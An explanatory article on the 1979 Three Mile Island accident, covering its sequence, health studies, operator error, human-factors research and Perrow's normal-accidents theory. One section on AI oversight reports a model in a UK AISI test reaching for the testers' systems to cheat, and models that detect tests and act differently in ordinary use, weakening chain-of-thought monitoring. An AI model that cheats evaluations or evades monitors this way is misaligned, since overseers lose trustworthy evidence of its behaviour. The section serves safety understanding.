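# The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and its lessons for automation and AI safety

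## What happened at Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident was the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. It is still the most serious accident at a commercial nuclear power plant in the United States, although little radiation escaped. The utility Metropolitan Edison ran the plant, which had two reactors and stood on an island in the Susquehanna River. The accident destroyed Unit 2, which had entered commercial service three months earlier.

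The accident changed how the United States regulates nuclear power and how researchers study human error. The sociologist Charles Perrow made it the central case for his theory that some complex systems must eventually fail. People who write about AI safety now cite it too, usually for the misleading instruments in the control room, Perrow's theory, or the earlier warnings that went unheeded.

Most of the detailed record comes from two investigations. President Jimmy Carter set up the Kemeny Commission, a twelve-member panel led by the mathematician John Kemeny, and it reported in October 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, commissioned the Rogovin inquiry from an outside law firm, and it reported in January 1980.

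### How the reactor was meant to stay cool

Unit 2 was a pressurized water reactor. Uranium atoms split in the core and heat the water around them. Pumps circulate that water through a closed loop at roughly 2,150 pounds per square inch, which keeps it liquid at around 600°F. The loop passes through steam generators, where heat flows through metal tubes into a separate supply of water, the feedwater. The feedwater boils, and its steam turns the turbine that generates electricity. A plant that loses its feedwater therefore loses both its normal means of cooling the reactor and its means of making electricity.

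A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Control rods drop into the core and stop the splitting of atoms almost at once, but the radioactive fragments from earlier fission keep decaying and giving off heat. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is about 6 percent of the reactor's previous output, which for Unit 2 was about 160 megawatts. It falls quickly over the first hours but remains enough to melt fuel that has no water around it.

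The pressurizer, a tank that is part water and part steam, keeps the loop at a steady pressure because the steam compresses when the water swells and expands when the water shrinks. The relief valve, which engineers call the PORV, sits on top of the tank. It opens when the pressure climbs too high and should close again when the pressure comes down. If it sticks open, operators can shut a second valve on the same line, called the block valve. In a loss-of-coolant accident, water escapes from the loop, and the falling pressure automatically starts the emergency injection pumps, which push fresh water into the reactor at high pressure.

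### The morning of March 28

The accident began in the polishers, tanks of resin that filtered dissolved minerals out of the feedwater. During the night, a crew under the shift foreman, Fred Scheimann, was using air and water to break up resin that had clogged a line from one of the tanks. Water had probably leaked through a faulty valve into the compressed-air system that worked the polishers' valves, and those valves suddenly closed. The same kind of leak had occurred at least twice before at Unit 2.

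At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m., with the plant at 97 percent power, the feedwater pumps stopped. The turbine shut down two seconds later. The water in the reactor loop could no longer shed its heat, so it warmed and expanded. The pressure rose to 2,255 pounds per square inch, and the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped and fission ended.

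So far the plant had responded normally. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen to 2,205 pounds per square inch, the point at which the relief valve should have closed. The valve stuck open, as one of the same kind had at an Ohio plant in 1977, and let water and steam out of the reactor loop for the next 2 hours and 22 minutes.

Meanwhile, a separate fault distracted the operators. Three emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, but a closed valve on each of the two lines kept their water from reaching the steam generators, which boiled dry in under two minutes. The valves should have been open. Staff had closed them for a test two days earlier, and the Kemeny Commission could not establish whether anyone had reopened them. An operator, Craig Faust, found the problem eight minutes into the accident and opened both valves. The delay did not significantly affect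 the damage, but it added to the confusion.

The decision that did matter was an earlier one, to cut back the emergency injection of water. Injection started automatically two minutes into the accident, at about 1,000 gallons a minute. About two and a half minutes later, the operator Edward Frederick shut off one of the two pumps and reduced the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The water level in the pressurizer was rising, and he and his colleagues took this to mean that the reactor had too much water. In fact, the water in the loop was about to boil. At five and a half minutes, steam bubbles began to form and pushed more water up into the pressurizer. The operators responded by draining still more water from the loop through the let-down system, the piping that ordinarily draws off a small surplus.

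For the next hour, the four large pumps that circulated water through the core kept the core cool enough, even as the water turned into a mixture of water and steam. Shortly after 5:00 a.m., the mixture made the pumps shake so hard that the operators feared damage to the pumps and piping. They turned off two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. The steam then separated from the water, which settled and began to expose the top of the core.

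By 6:15 the water had fallen below the top of the fuel. At 6:22 someone finally closed the block valve, which stopped the leak. Accounts differ on who suggested closing it, and Frederick once testified that he and the others could think of nothing else to try. The crew did not restore full injection for almost another hour, and the Commission found no explanation for the delay. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been uncovered, and parts of it had reached 3,500 to 4,000°F or more. At those temperatures the zirconium alloy around the fuel reacts with steam and produces hydrogen.

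Radiation alarms were now sounding across the plant, and at 7:24 the station manager, Gary Miller, declared a general emergency. The operators had turned the injection pumps back up a few minutes earlier, but only for 18 minutes. At 8:26 they turned the pumps up again and kept the flow fairly high, which covered the core with water again by about 10:30.

From 11:38 a.m. until 3:08 p.m. the operators tried to lower the reactor's pressure by opening the block valve and sharply cutting injection, and part of the core lost its water a second time. At 1:50 p.m. people in the control room heard a thud. Hydrogen had exploded in the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor, and a chart recorded a pressure spike of 28 pounds per square inch. The staff attributed the noise to a ventilation damper and the spike to a possible instrument fault. No one recognized the explosion until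 late the next day. Shortly before 8:00 p.m. the operators got one of the big circulating pumps running again, and the core had steady cooling for the first time in more than fourteen hours.

It took years to learn how bad the damage was. Miller, who knew by 8:00 that morning that some fuel had failed, later testified that he had not really believed the core was substantially uncovered. In 1982 engineers lowered a camera into the reactor and found a cavity where the upper part of the core had been. Later examination showed that about half of the core had melted and roughly 20 tons of molten material had run to the bottom of the steel reactor vessel, which contained it.

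### The water balance

About 220 gallons of water a minute escaped through the stuck valve. Over the first 100 minutes, the valve and the let-down system together drained about 32,000 gallons, an average of 320 a minute, so the operators were draining around 100 gallons a minute through the let-down system on top of the leak.

| Situation | Water in (gallons a minute) | Water out | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
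| Full injection, valve stuck open | about 1,000 | 220 | gain of about 780 |
| Injection cut back, valve stuck open | under 100 | 220 | loss of more than 120 |
| Injection cut back, let-down draining as well | under 100 | about 320 | loss of more than 220 |

At the last of these rates, the loop would lose at least 22,000 gallons in 100 minutes. The 32,000 gallons that escaped were more than a third of its capacity, so it held somewhat under 96,000 gallons. Close to a quarter of the reactor's water was therefore gone, and had not been replaced, by about the time the last circulating pumps stopped.

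If the operators had left both injection pumps running, the pumps would have supplied more than four times as much water as was leaking out. The loop would have filled, the surplus would have run out through the stuck valve, and the fuel would have stayed under water even if nobody had found the valve. One pump at full flow, around 500 gallons a minute, would also have been enough, even with the let-down system open. These are average figures, and the true flow through the valve varied as steam replaced water, but the margin is far too wide for that to change the conclusion. The Kemeny Commission also concluded that, with the pumps left on, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience to the utility.

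### The emergency of March 30 to April 1

Public alarm peaked two days later, after the worst of the danger had passed. By then the company had lost much of its credibility. On Wednesday morning Lieutenant Governor William Scranton, relying on information from Metropolitan Edison, had told reporters that everything was under control. That afternoon he told them, "This situation is more complex than the company first led us to believe." The company had assured Robert Reid, mayor of nearby Middletown, at 11:00 a.m. that no radioactive particles had escaped. Less than a minute after he hung up, he heard on his car radio that they had.

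On Friday, March 30, operators moved radioactive gas between tanks at the plant, and some of it leaked out through the stack. A helicopter directly above the stack measured 1,200 millirem an hour. (A millirem is a unit of radiation dose; a chest X-ray gives about 6.) Staff at NRC headquarters near Washington had just estimated the dose people on the ground might receive from a release from the plant's gas tanks, and by coincidence their figure was also 1,200. They mistook the helicopter reading for a ground-level measurement that confirmed their estimate, and an NRC official advised the state to evacuate people downwind out to 10 miles. Readings on the ground were far lower.

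Governor Dick Thornburgh doubted the advice and held off. He first asked people within 10 miles to stay indoors. Then, after speaking with the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, he advised pregnant women and preschool children within 5 miles of the plant to leave, and closed schools in that area. Many more people left than he had advised to leave. A later survey for the NRC estimated that about 144,000 people within 15 miles left temporarily.

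The second scare was over a bubble of hydrogen that had collected at the top of the reactor vessel. On Saturday some NRC staff calculated that radiation was splitting the cooling water and adding oxygen to the bubble. Hydrogen with enough oxygen will explode, and an explosion inside the vessel could have broken it open. An Associated Press report that evening warned that the bubble might become explosive within days. The calculation was wrong because, in a pressurized reactor with so much extra hydrogen dissolved in its water, the hydrogen recombines with oxygen as fast as radiation frees it, so oxygen could not build up. Outside specialists had persuaded most of the NRC's experts of this by Sunday, April 1, the day President Carter toured the plant, and the bubble was shrinking as operators bled the gas away. Hydrogen had been able to explode on Wednesday because it had mixed with ordinary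 air in the containment building.

*The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened in cinemas on March 16, so some people already had a picture of such an accident. In the film, operators misread a stuck water gauge and nearly uncover the core, and a physicist says a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable.

### Radiation, health and the courts

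Three employees who entered the building next to the reactor at about noon on the first day found radiation levels as high as 1,000 rem (1 million millirem) an hour in places. Almost none of this radiation reached people outside the plant. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average dose to the roughly 2 million people in the surrounding area at about 1 millirem, compared with a natural background there of 100 to 125 millirem a year. A person at the edge of the site for the whole accident would have received less than 100 millirem.

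The Kemeny Commission projected 0.7 additional cancer deaths from doses like these. It multiplied the collective dose by an estimated number of deaths per person-rem. A dose of a thousandth of a rem to each of 2 million people, for example, is a collective dose of 2,000 person-rem. The Commission assumed, as radiation regulators generally do, that risk stays proportional to dose however small the dose is. The 0.7 is an average over possible outcomes, and corresponds to about a 50 percent chance that the accident would cause no cancer deaths, a 35 percent chance of one, a 12 percent chance of two, and a little over a 3 percent chance of three or more. About 325,000 of the same people were expected to die of cancer from other causes, so no study of death rates could detect the difference.

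The Commission judged that the main health effect was severe mental distress, which was short-lived for most people. The distress was worst among people living within 5 miles of the plant and among families with preschool children, the group the governor's advice had singled out.

For *Cancer Near the Three Mile Island Nuclear Plant* (1990), Maureen Hatch and colleagues at Columbia University collected hospital records of 5,493 cancers diagnosed between 1975 and 1985 among the roughly 160,000 people living within 10 miles of the plant. They divided the area into 69 tracts, modeled how much of the plant's emissions the wind had carried to each, and compared cancer rates before and after the accident. They found no link between the accident's emissions and adult leukemia or childhood cancers as a group, where radiation damage should show most readily. Rates of lung cancer and non-Hodgkin's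 lymphoma were higher in tracts with higher emissions. However, the team had only indirect information on smoking, and lung cancer was also associated with natural background radiation. They concluded that the overall pattern was not convincing evidence of harm. In a second paper, in 1991, the same group found that the odds of cancer after the accident were about 1.2 times as high close to the plant as farther away, but the modeled emissions did not explain the difference. One possible reason was that worried residents received closer medical attention.

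Steve Wing and colleagues at the University of North Carolina dissented in *A Reevaluation of Cancer Incidence Near the Three Mile Island Nuclear Plant* (1997), a reanalysis of the Columbia data that grew out of work for people suing the plant's owners. After adjusting for income and similar differences between tracts, they found that the incidence of all cancers combined, of lung cancer and of leukemia each increased with estimated exposure. The slope for lung cancer was three times that for all cancers together and about three standard errors from zero, which chance alone would seldom produce. They also objected that Hatch's group had accepted the official doses, which were too low to cause a visible rise in cancer, and so had to attribute any rise to something else. Wing's group argued that the doses might have been much larger than the monitors recorded, and pointed to residents' accounts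 of reddened skin, hair loss and nausea at the time of the accident.

Wing's point about circular reasoning is fair, but his reading requires doses that are very hard to accept. Risk estimates based on atomic bomb survivors imply that a 10 percent rise in cancer takes a dose of around 20 rem, about 200 times the NRC's estimate of the highest dose anyone at the site boundary received. Lung cancers caused by radiation also usually take a decade or so to appear, and these records stop six years after the accident. *Long-Term Follow-Up of the Residents of the Three Mile Island Accident Area* (2003), a longer study by Evelyn Talbott and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh, also casts doubt on his reading. They traced 32,135 people who had lived within 5 miles of the plant and counted their deaths through 1998. Cancer deaths were about 4 percent above the local rate among men and level with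 it among women. The team did not rule out every link between dose and cancers of the blood and lymph.

In 1981 the plant's owners and their insurers settled a class action for $25 million. Most of it was for economic losses, and $5 million went to a public health fund that later paid for the Columbia study. About 2,000 people also sued over cancers and other illnesses. In 1996 a federal judge, Sylvia Rambo, excluded much of the expert testimony that radiation doses had been high and dismissed the cases for lack of evidence. In 1999 an appeals court upheld her ruling against the ten plaintiffs whose claims served as test cases, but held that it could not automatically bind the rest. The remaining cases also ended without any court finding that the accident had made someone ill.

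### The cleanup and Unit 1

Cleaning up Unit 2 took until the end of 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Nobody entered the reactor building until July 1980, after the utility had vented about 43,000 curies of radioactive krypton gas from it. Workers lifted the top off the reactor vessel in 1984 and removed fuel from October 1985 to January 1990. The debris went to a federal laboratory in Idaho. Workers then spent more than two years evaporating the 2.23 million gallons of contaminated water left by the accident. According to the NRC, about 1 percent of the fuel is still inside. A specialist company took over the license in 2020 and is responsible for dismantling the rest of the unit.

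The accident did not damage Unit 1, which restarted in October 1985 and closed in September 2019. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy its power for 20 years if the owner, Constellation, brought it back. The NRC completed its environmental review of the restart in September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Federal regulators quoted in The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027* (2026) expect the reactor to produce electricity again by mid-2027.

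## Misleading instruments and the charge of operator error

The operators who cut back the emergency injection wrongly believed that the relief valve had closed and that the reactor had too much water. In each case, an instrument that worked well enough in normal operation supported the mistake.

A misleading indicator is a signal that normally matches the condition people want to know about but stops matching it when something fails. A car's fuel gauge, for example, responds to a float in the tank, so it reflects the fuel level only while the float moves freely.

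### Four signals in the control room

The relief valve's indicator lamp was misleading because it was lit only while electric power reached the mechanism that opened the valve. A working valve closes when it loses power, so a dark lamp normally meant a closed valve. On March 28 the power stopped and the lamp went dark, but the valve stayed open. The Kemeny Commission (formally the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island) found that the operators relied on the lamp and did not heed other signs of a leak. The lamp was installed after the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, yet a lamp wired this way could not show that the valve was stuck.

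Operators used the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much water was in the whole loop, which no gauge measured directly. This normally works because the top of the pressurizer is the only part of the loop that contains steam. The rest is full of liquid water, which hardly compresses, so the level in the pressurizer rises when the loop gains water and falls when it loses water.

On March 28 the water level in the pressurizer rose while the core was losing water, for two reasons. First, the leak was at the top of the pressurizer, so escaping steam lowered the pressure there and water flowed up from the rest of the loop. A leak in a pipe elsewhere would have made the level fall. Second, as the pressure dropped, water outside the pressurizer began to boil. Water at 600°F stays liquid only above about 1,540 pounds per square inch. Steam at such pressures takes up more than ten times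 as much room as the water it came from, so a little boiling pushed a lot of water up into the pressurizer. Similarly, when someone opens a warm bottle of soda, the liquid climbs the neck even though the amount of soda hasn't increased.

The operators could have caught the mistake from the pressure gauge. Adding too much water squeezes the steam in the pressurizer and raises the pressure. At Unit 2 the water level was rising while the pressure was low, which was consistent with a leak from the top of the pressurizer but not with overfilling alone. The control room displayed both pressure and temperature, but the operators had to work out for themselves that the two together meant the water was turning to steam. As the Commission noted, nothing in the control room showed this directly.

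The pipe that carried steam away from the relief valve had a temperature sensor, and a high reading should have indicated that the valve was open. But the pipe had been hot for weeks because a valve was leaking slightly. Plant procedures called for closing the block valve whenever the pipe exceeded 130°F, yet it was still open even though the temperature had been well above that. On the morning of the accident, the operators discounted the high readings because of the old leak and, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, because the relief valve had opened briefly at the start. Nobody had given them adequate information about how hot the pipe should get after a normal opening.

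The start of emergency injection should also have suggested a leak. But the pressure drop that triggers it can also occur when the water cools and shrinks after a shutdown. Injection had started so often without a leak that its start no longer signaled one. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 of 500 shutdowns involve a leak, and that injection starts in all 10 and in 98 of the other 490, or one in five. Only 10 of the 108 starts, about 9 percent, would then mean a leak.

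The pipe was hot because steam was pouring through it, and injection started because the leak had lowered the pressure. Both signals were correct, so they were not misleading indicators in the sense defined here. The operators discounted them because they had often seen them when nothing serious was wrong. The lamp needed a sensor on the valve itself, whereas repairing the leak that existed before the accident would have made the temperature reading useful as a warning again.

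Once the operators believed the valve was closed, they could blame each odd reading on a separate small fault. About 32 minutes into the accident, sensors measuring the temperature of the water leaving the core went above 700°F, the top of their range, and the staff assumed the sensors were broken. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, about six minutes later the operators switched off two pumps that had been removing water from the floor of the reactor building for nearly half an hour, without asking where the water was coming from.

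### Alarms and training

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones or pick out the ones that mattered. The engineering firm Burns and Roe had recognized this danger while designing the plant but never resolved it. Many alarms were also on before the accident, and a shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 lit in the control room.

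Other parts of the control room made matters worse. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. A maintenance tag covered the light for one of the closed emergency feedwater valves. The printer that listed alarms fell more than an hour behind events and jammed at one point. An operator had complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but according to the Commission the utility took no corrective action. The commissioners thought the room might be adequate for normal operation, but they agreed that a few fairly cheap improvements would have made the accident much easier to manage.

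The operators' training added to the danger because it had taught them to avoid "going solid", which means letting the pressurizer fill completely with water. Without a cushion of steam, a little extra water or heat can make the pressure jump and damage equipment, so it makes sense to avoid a full pressurizer in normal operation. During a leak, keeping the core covered matters far more, but the operators had learned to hold the level steady and cut injection to do so. They knew in general terms that the reactor's water could boil, but nobody had trained them specifically in the dangers of boiling in the core. Metropolitan Edison believed that boiling had occurred in an incident a year earlier, but still had not stressed the hazard to them.

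### Was it operator error?

The case against the operators is that the core would have stayed covered if they had left the emergency pumps alone. They also had a gauge showing low pressure, a hot pipe and a procedure that called for closing the block valve. Several investigations in 1979 concluded that operator error was the fundamental cause. Time's *Human error is to blame*, an article on a report by NRC staff, contrasted the findings with a film Metropolitan Edison was showing to visitors, which blamed equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and the operators.

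The Kemeny Commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor in turning an incident into a serious accident, but held that this did not explain the fundamental causes. The operators' training had given too little attention to serious accidents, and their procedures were so confusing that they could be read as supporting what the operators did. The control room was badly designed for emergencies. Nobody had passed on the lessons of earlier incidents, including one that had prompted an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, to write a warning memo 13 months before the accident.

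The best evidence for the Commission's view is that other people made the same mistake. When a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, the operators there also interfered with the injection, apparently because the pressurizer level was rising. The Commission found the same lack of understanding inside the NRC and among the utility's suppliers. If separate crews misread the same gauge, replacing one crew will not prevent the next accident. Someone should still have acted on the hot pipe in the weeks before the accident, but the plant's managers were at least as much at fault for that as the four men on shift. Perrow went further than the Commission and argued that such operator actions look like errors only in hindsight.

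The word "mindset" came up repeatedly in the testimony. Roger Mattson, who directed the NRC's Division of Systems Safety, used it five times in 10 minutes. He said safety analysts had regarded the operator as "a force for good" who could only improve the outcome, so they thought it was cautious to leave operators out of their calculations. The Commission concluded that the industry had put enormous effort into equipment but had failed to recognize that the people running a plant were also a safety system.

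The same mindset led regulators and designers to focus on the wrong accidents. They studied what they saw as the worst equipment failure, the sudden break of a huge pipe, and assumed that a plant able to survive this could handle anything smaller. But a large break happens so fast that automatic equipment has to deal with it, while a small leak can leave the outcome to the operators. The Reactor Safety Study, a federal study from 1974, had found that leaks of the size at Three Mile Island were much more likely than large breaks and could have the same consequences. US plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years by the time of the accident, and the Commission said that, on the study's figures, an accident like this one should have been expected in that time. The NRC had not used the study systematically in its design reviews.

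### What researchers took from the accident

The accident prompted much research on human error. The engineer T. B. Sheridan, in *Human error*, credits it with motivating efforts to define and classify people's mistakes. Three works from the following decade or so remain central, though only one discusses the accident.

*Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (Rasmussen, 1983) describes three levels of behavior. At the skill-based level, a person acts smoothly and without conscious control, as in riding a bicycle. At the rule-based level, the person recognizes a familiar situation and applies a stored rule or procedure. At the knowledge-based level, the situation is unfamiliar and no rule applies, so the person has to set an explicit goal, reason from a mental model of how the system works, and predict what each possible plan would do.

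Rasmussen also argued that people use the same instrument reading differently at each level. It can be a *signal*, a continuous quantity that guides movement; a *sign*, which triggers a rule; or a *symbol*, which stands for a property of the system and can be used to reason about causes. People find it hard to switch from signs to symbols, which he illustrated with the Three Mile Island operators' testimony to Congress. Edward Frederick said he had interpreted the pressurizer gauge through the emergency procedure, which assumed the accidents the designers had anticipated. He said of the plant's measurements, "They are all implied measurements." Craig Faust said that he and his colleagues had been trying to work out which procedure to follow, and that the one they needed had not been written. In Rasmussen's terms, a high pressurizer level was a sign that triggered the rule to cut injection.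 The operators could have found the leak if they had used the level as a symbol and considered it together with the low pressure.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which does not mention Three Mile Island, the University College London psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. A designer who considers people unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with the tasks nobody knew how to automate. The operator must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who has mostly watched will be out of practice when an emergency demands more skill than usual. Watching is also difficult, because experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

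Bainbridge added that it is ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions do not cover a situation. That describes Faust's position well. Bainbridge's account of operators taking over from automation fits the accident less well, since the automatic injection worked and the damage came from people overriding it. She thought a reactor needed a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, but that manual shutdown could be suitable where a process could be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. The operators at Unit 2 had more than an hour before the core was uncovered, but they did not correctly understand what was wrong.

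James Reason's 1990 paper *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* distinguished active failures from latent ones. An active failure is an error or violation with an immediate harmful effect, usually committed by someone at the controls. A latent failure is a decision or action whose damage may not appear until it combines with a local trigger, such as an operator's error or a technical fault, and breaches the system's defenses. Designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff are the most likely to commit latent failures. The paper draws on Bhopal, Challenger, Chernobyl and other disasters, but does not mention Three Mile Island. Reason's book *Human Error*, published the same year, names the accident among the cases that had revealed the importance of latent errors, in a chapter called *Latent errors and systems disasters*.

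Reason's evidence was an analysis of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which US utilities have inspected one another since the accident, had identified 387 root causes in these reports. Human performance problems made up 52 percent of the causes, but Reason estimated that operators had initiated only about 8 percent of the total. Most of the other human problems came from maintenance and managers' decisions.

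Reason compared latent failures to "resident pathogens" in the body, but he acknowledged that the comparison's terms were vague and that it would be of little use if investigators could identify latent failures only after an accident. Three Mile Island is somewhat reassuring on this second point, because the hot pipe, the permanently lit alarms and the operator's complaint about the control room were all on record beforehand. It is harder to say whether anyone could have picked them out from the many faults that never led to an accident.

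### Human oversight of AI

People who oversee AI systems also rely on indirect evidence. They test a model because they cannot directly observe how it will behave in future use. Many models also write out their reasoning in ordinary language as they work, and overseers read this chain of thought because the computation behind the answers is hard to follow. Test scores and written reasoning are useful, but both can become misleading.

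When a model cheats on a test, its score no longer reflects its ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, once gave a model a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for this kind of cheating and treats the monitor's count as a minimum because it may miss some cases.

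The pressurizer is a closer parallel to written reasoning. Its water level was a good guide to the water in the loop as long as steam could collect nowhere else. Similarly, a chain of thought is a good guide to a model's reasoning as long as the model has to write that reasoning down to solve a hard problem. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended reading it for signs of intended misbehavior, alongside other safety methods, but warned that the opportunity might be fragile. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two ways this monitoring could weaken. Better initial training and some design changes let models solve more without writing anything down, and later stages of training can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI's researchers concluded that more capable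 models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, although they called their measures of both effects imperfect. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) similarly concluded that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing.

The comparison fails because an AI model can react to the test itself. The relief valve would have stuck whether or not anyone was looking at the lamp, and the other instruments kept registering the effects of the leak. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that recognizes a test may give the answers that evaluators expect and act differently in ordinary use.

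This weakens the most obvious lesson of the accident, which is to check one instrument against another. If two gauges each miss one fault in 100 and fail independently, both will miss only one fault in 10,000. The gain disappears if a single cause misleads both. A model that detects it is being tested could produce a good score, harmless actions and reassuring reasoning, and there might be no equivalent of the hot pipe to contradict them. AI does have one advantage over a reactor, because researchers can deliberately train a fault into a copy of a model to find out whether their monitors catch it, whereas nobody would uncover a working reactor core to test the gauges.

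Bainbridge's argument applies more directly, because it concerns the person watching. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies it to office work in which AI agents do the task and a person is supposed to step in if something goes wrong. That person faces long stretches in which nothing happens, and loses practice at the work. Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgment is not good enough, the human monitor has no sound basis for deciding which of them to accept. She concluded that where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, it has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. Developers who want to keep a model's reasoning readable may have to accept a similar loss of efficiency.

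## Whether accidents in complex systems are inevitable

The investigators of 1979 recommended better instruments, training and procedures. Charles Perrow thought these changes were useful but minor. He believed that the plant's structure caused the accident, and that even a well-run plant of the same kind would eventually have another.

### Perrow's theory

Perrow studied organizations and, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, had never thought about industrial accidents until the government's Kemeny Commission asked for his help with Three Mile Island. He wrote a paper for the commission, published an article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), and then extended the theory to chemical plants, aircraft, ships and dams in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984).

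A normal accident, or system accident, is one in which several failures interact in a way that nobody foresaw and that the people present cannot understand at the time. Perrow contrasted it with a component failure accident, in which failures follow a sequence that designers anticipated. He called system accidents normal in the sense that dying is normal, though each person does it only once. The word does not imply that they are frequent or disastrous. *Book Review*, an Ohio University course summary of the book, gives his estimates for US nuclear plants. The plants filed about 3,000 event reports a year, of which perhaps 10 percent described accidents rather than minor incidents, and 5 to 10 percent of those accidents were system accidents. That is 15 to 30 system accidents a year, almost all of them unknown to the public.

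Perrow held that two properties together make a system prone to such accidents. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in unplanned and hidden ways. At Unit 2, for example, water that leaked into a compressed-air line shut off the feedwater. Tight coupling means a system has so little slack that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. Its steps cannot be delayed or reordered, and there are few substitutes if something is missing.

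| System | Interactions | Coupling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | Mostly simple | Tight | Few hidden connections, but nobody can pause a flood once the wall gives way |
| University | Complex | Loose | Departments affect one another unpredictably, but a class can wait or another professor can teach it |
| Nuclear plant | Complex | Tight | Hidden connections, and heat that keeps coming after shutdown |

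The term excludes many famous disasters. In the 1999 edition of his book, Perrow attributed Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl to serious failures of management, as Critch and Krueger note in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). Before the Challenger launch, engineers warned that cold could make the booster seals fail, and managers overruled them. The pesticide plant at Bhopal was running with several safety systems out of service. At Chernobyl, Soviet officials knew the reactor had a dangerous flaw but had not properly explained it to the operators, who ran a test with safety systems switched off. In each case somebody could have predicted the outcome. Although Perrow excluded Chernobyl, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* that it unfolded very much as he had outlined.

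His argument that some accidents are inevitable has five steps:

1. In an interactively complex system, nobody can foresee every way in which small failures might combine.
2. If the system is also tightly coupled, an unforeseen combination spreads before the operators can work out what is happening.
3. Extra safety devices guard against known failures, but they also add parts that can fail and interact.
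4. Complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict central control, and no organization can fully have both.
5. Such a system will therefore have a serious accident sooner or later, however good its staff.

### Could anyone have foreseen the combination?

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins disputed the theory's account of its main example in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001). He argued that management failures, especially failures to pass on information, explain the accident without assuming that the technology made it inevitable. Much the same combination of failures had occurred at Davis-Besse in 1977, so the people who knew about that event could have predicted the one at Three Mile Island.

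Perrow had discussed the earlier event in his 1981 article. He pointed out that utilities sent the NRC thousands of reports a year, and that only hindsight shows which of them mattered. He also doubted that the right instruction was obvious. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox told operators to keep the injection pumps running, but within months that advice proved dangerous at another plant, and the instructions moved back toward the old ones.

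This explains why busy people missed the warning, but it does not show that the combination was unforeseeable. Hopkins has the better case on the 1979 accident. His objection is weaker against the general premise, because people who can foresee one combination cannot necessarily foresee them all.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that staff at Three Mile Island had become used to handling anomalies through informal workarounds. They call this reading complementary to Perrow's. "Normalization of deviance" is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the way an unsafe practice comes to seem acceptable because nothing bad has happened yet. The hot pipe below the relief valve, which staff had tolerated for weeks, fits this description well. But managers could have ended that practice, so the example supports Hopkins's view more than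 Perrow's.

Hopkins had also objected, in a 1999 paper, that nobody can measure complexity or coupling. Perrow conceded in the book that he had placed systems on his chart by his own judgment. This makes the theory hard to test. If a supposedly simple system has a baffling accident, a defender can reclassify it as complex, and if a complex system runs safely, the defender can say its accident has not happened yet.

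### Was there time to understand it?

Perrow's evidence for tight coupling was that the steam generators in a Babcock & Wilcox reactor could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in some other firms' designs. But the operators at Unit 2 had over an hour to save the core and didn't correctly understand what was happening.

The book's account of how people form explanations fits the morning of the accident better. An operator facing ambiguous readings makes a tentative guess and acts on it. If the first results agree with the guess, the operator forgets that it was tentative, and later readings that contradict it seem mysterious or appear to come from broken instruments. On this account, the hidden interactions caused most of the harm in 1979, and extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to question the first guess.

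### Do safety devices add to the danger?

One of Perrow's examples was the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where part of the fuel melted in 1966. A piece of zirconium sheet, which the builders had added because a safety committee insisted on it, tore loose and blocked the coolant. Perrow classed this as a component failure accident, but it shows how a safety device can start the trouble, and the relief valve at Three Mile Island was also a safety device.

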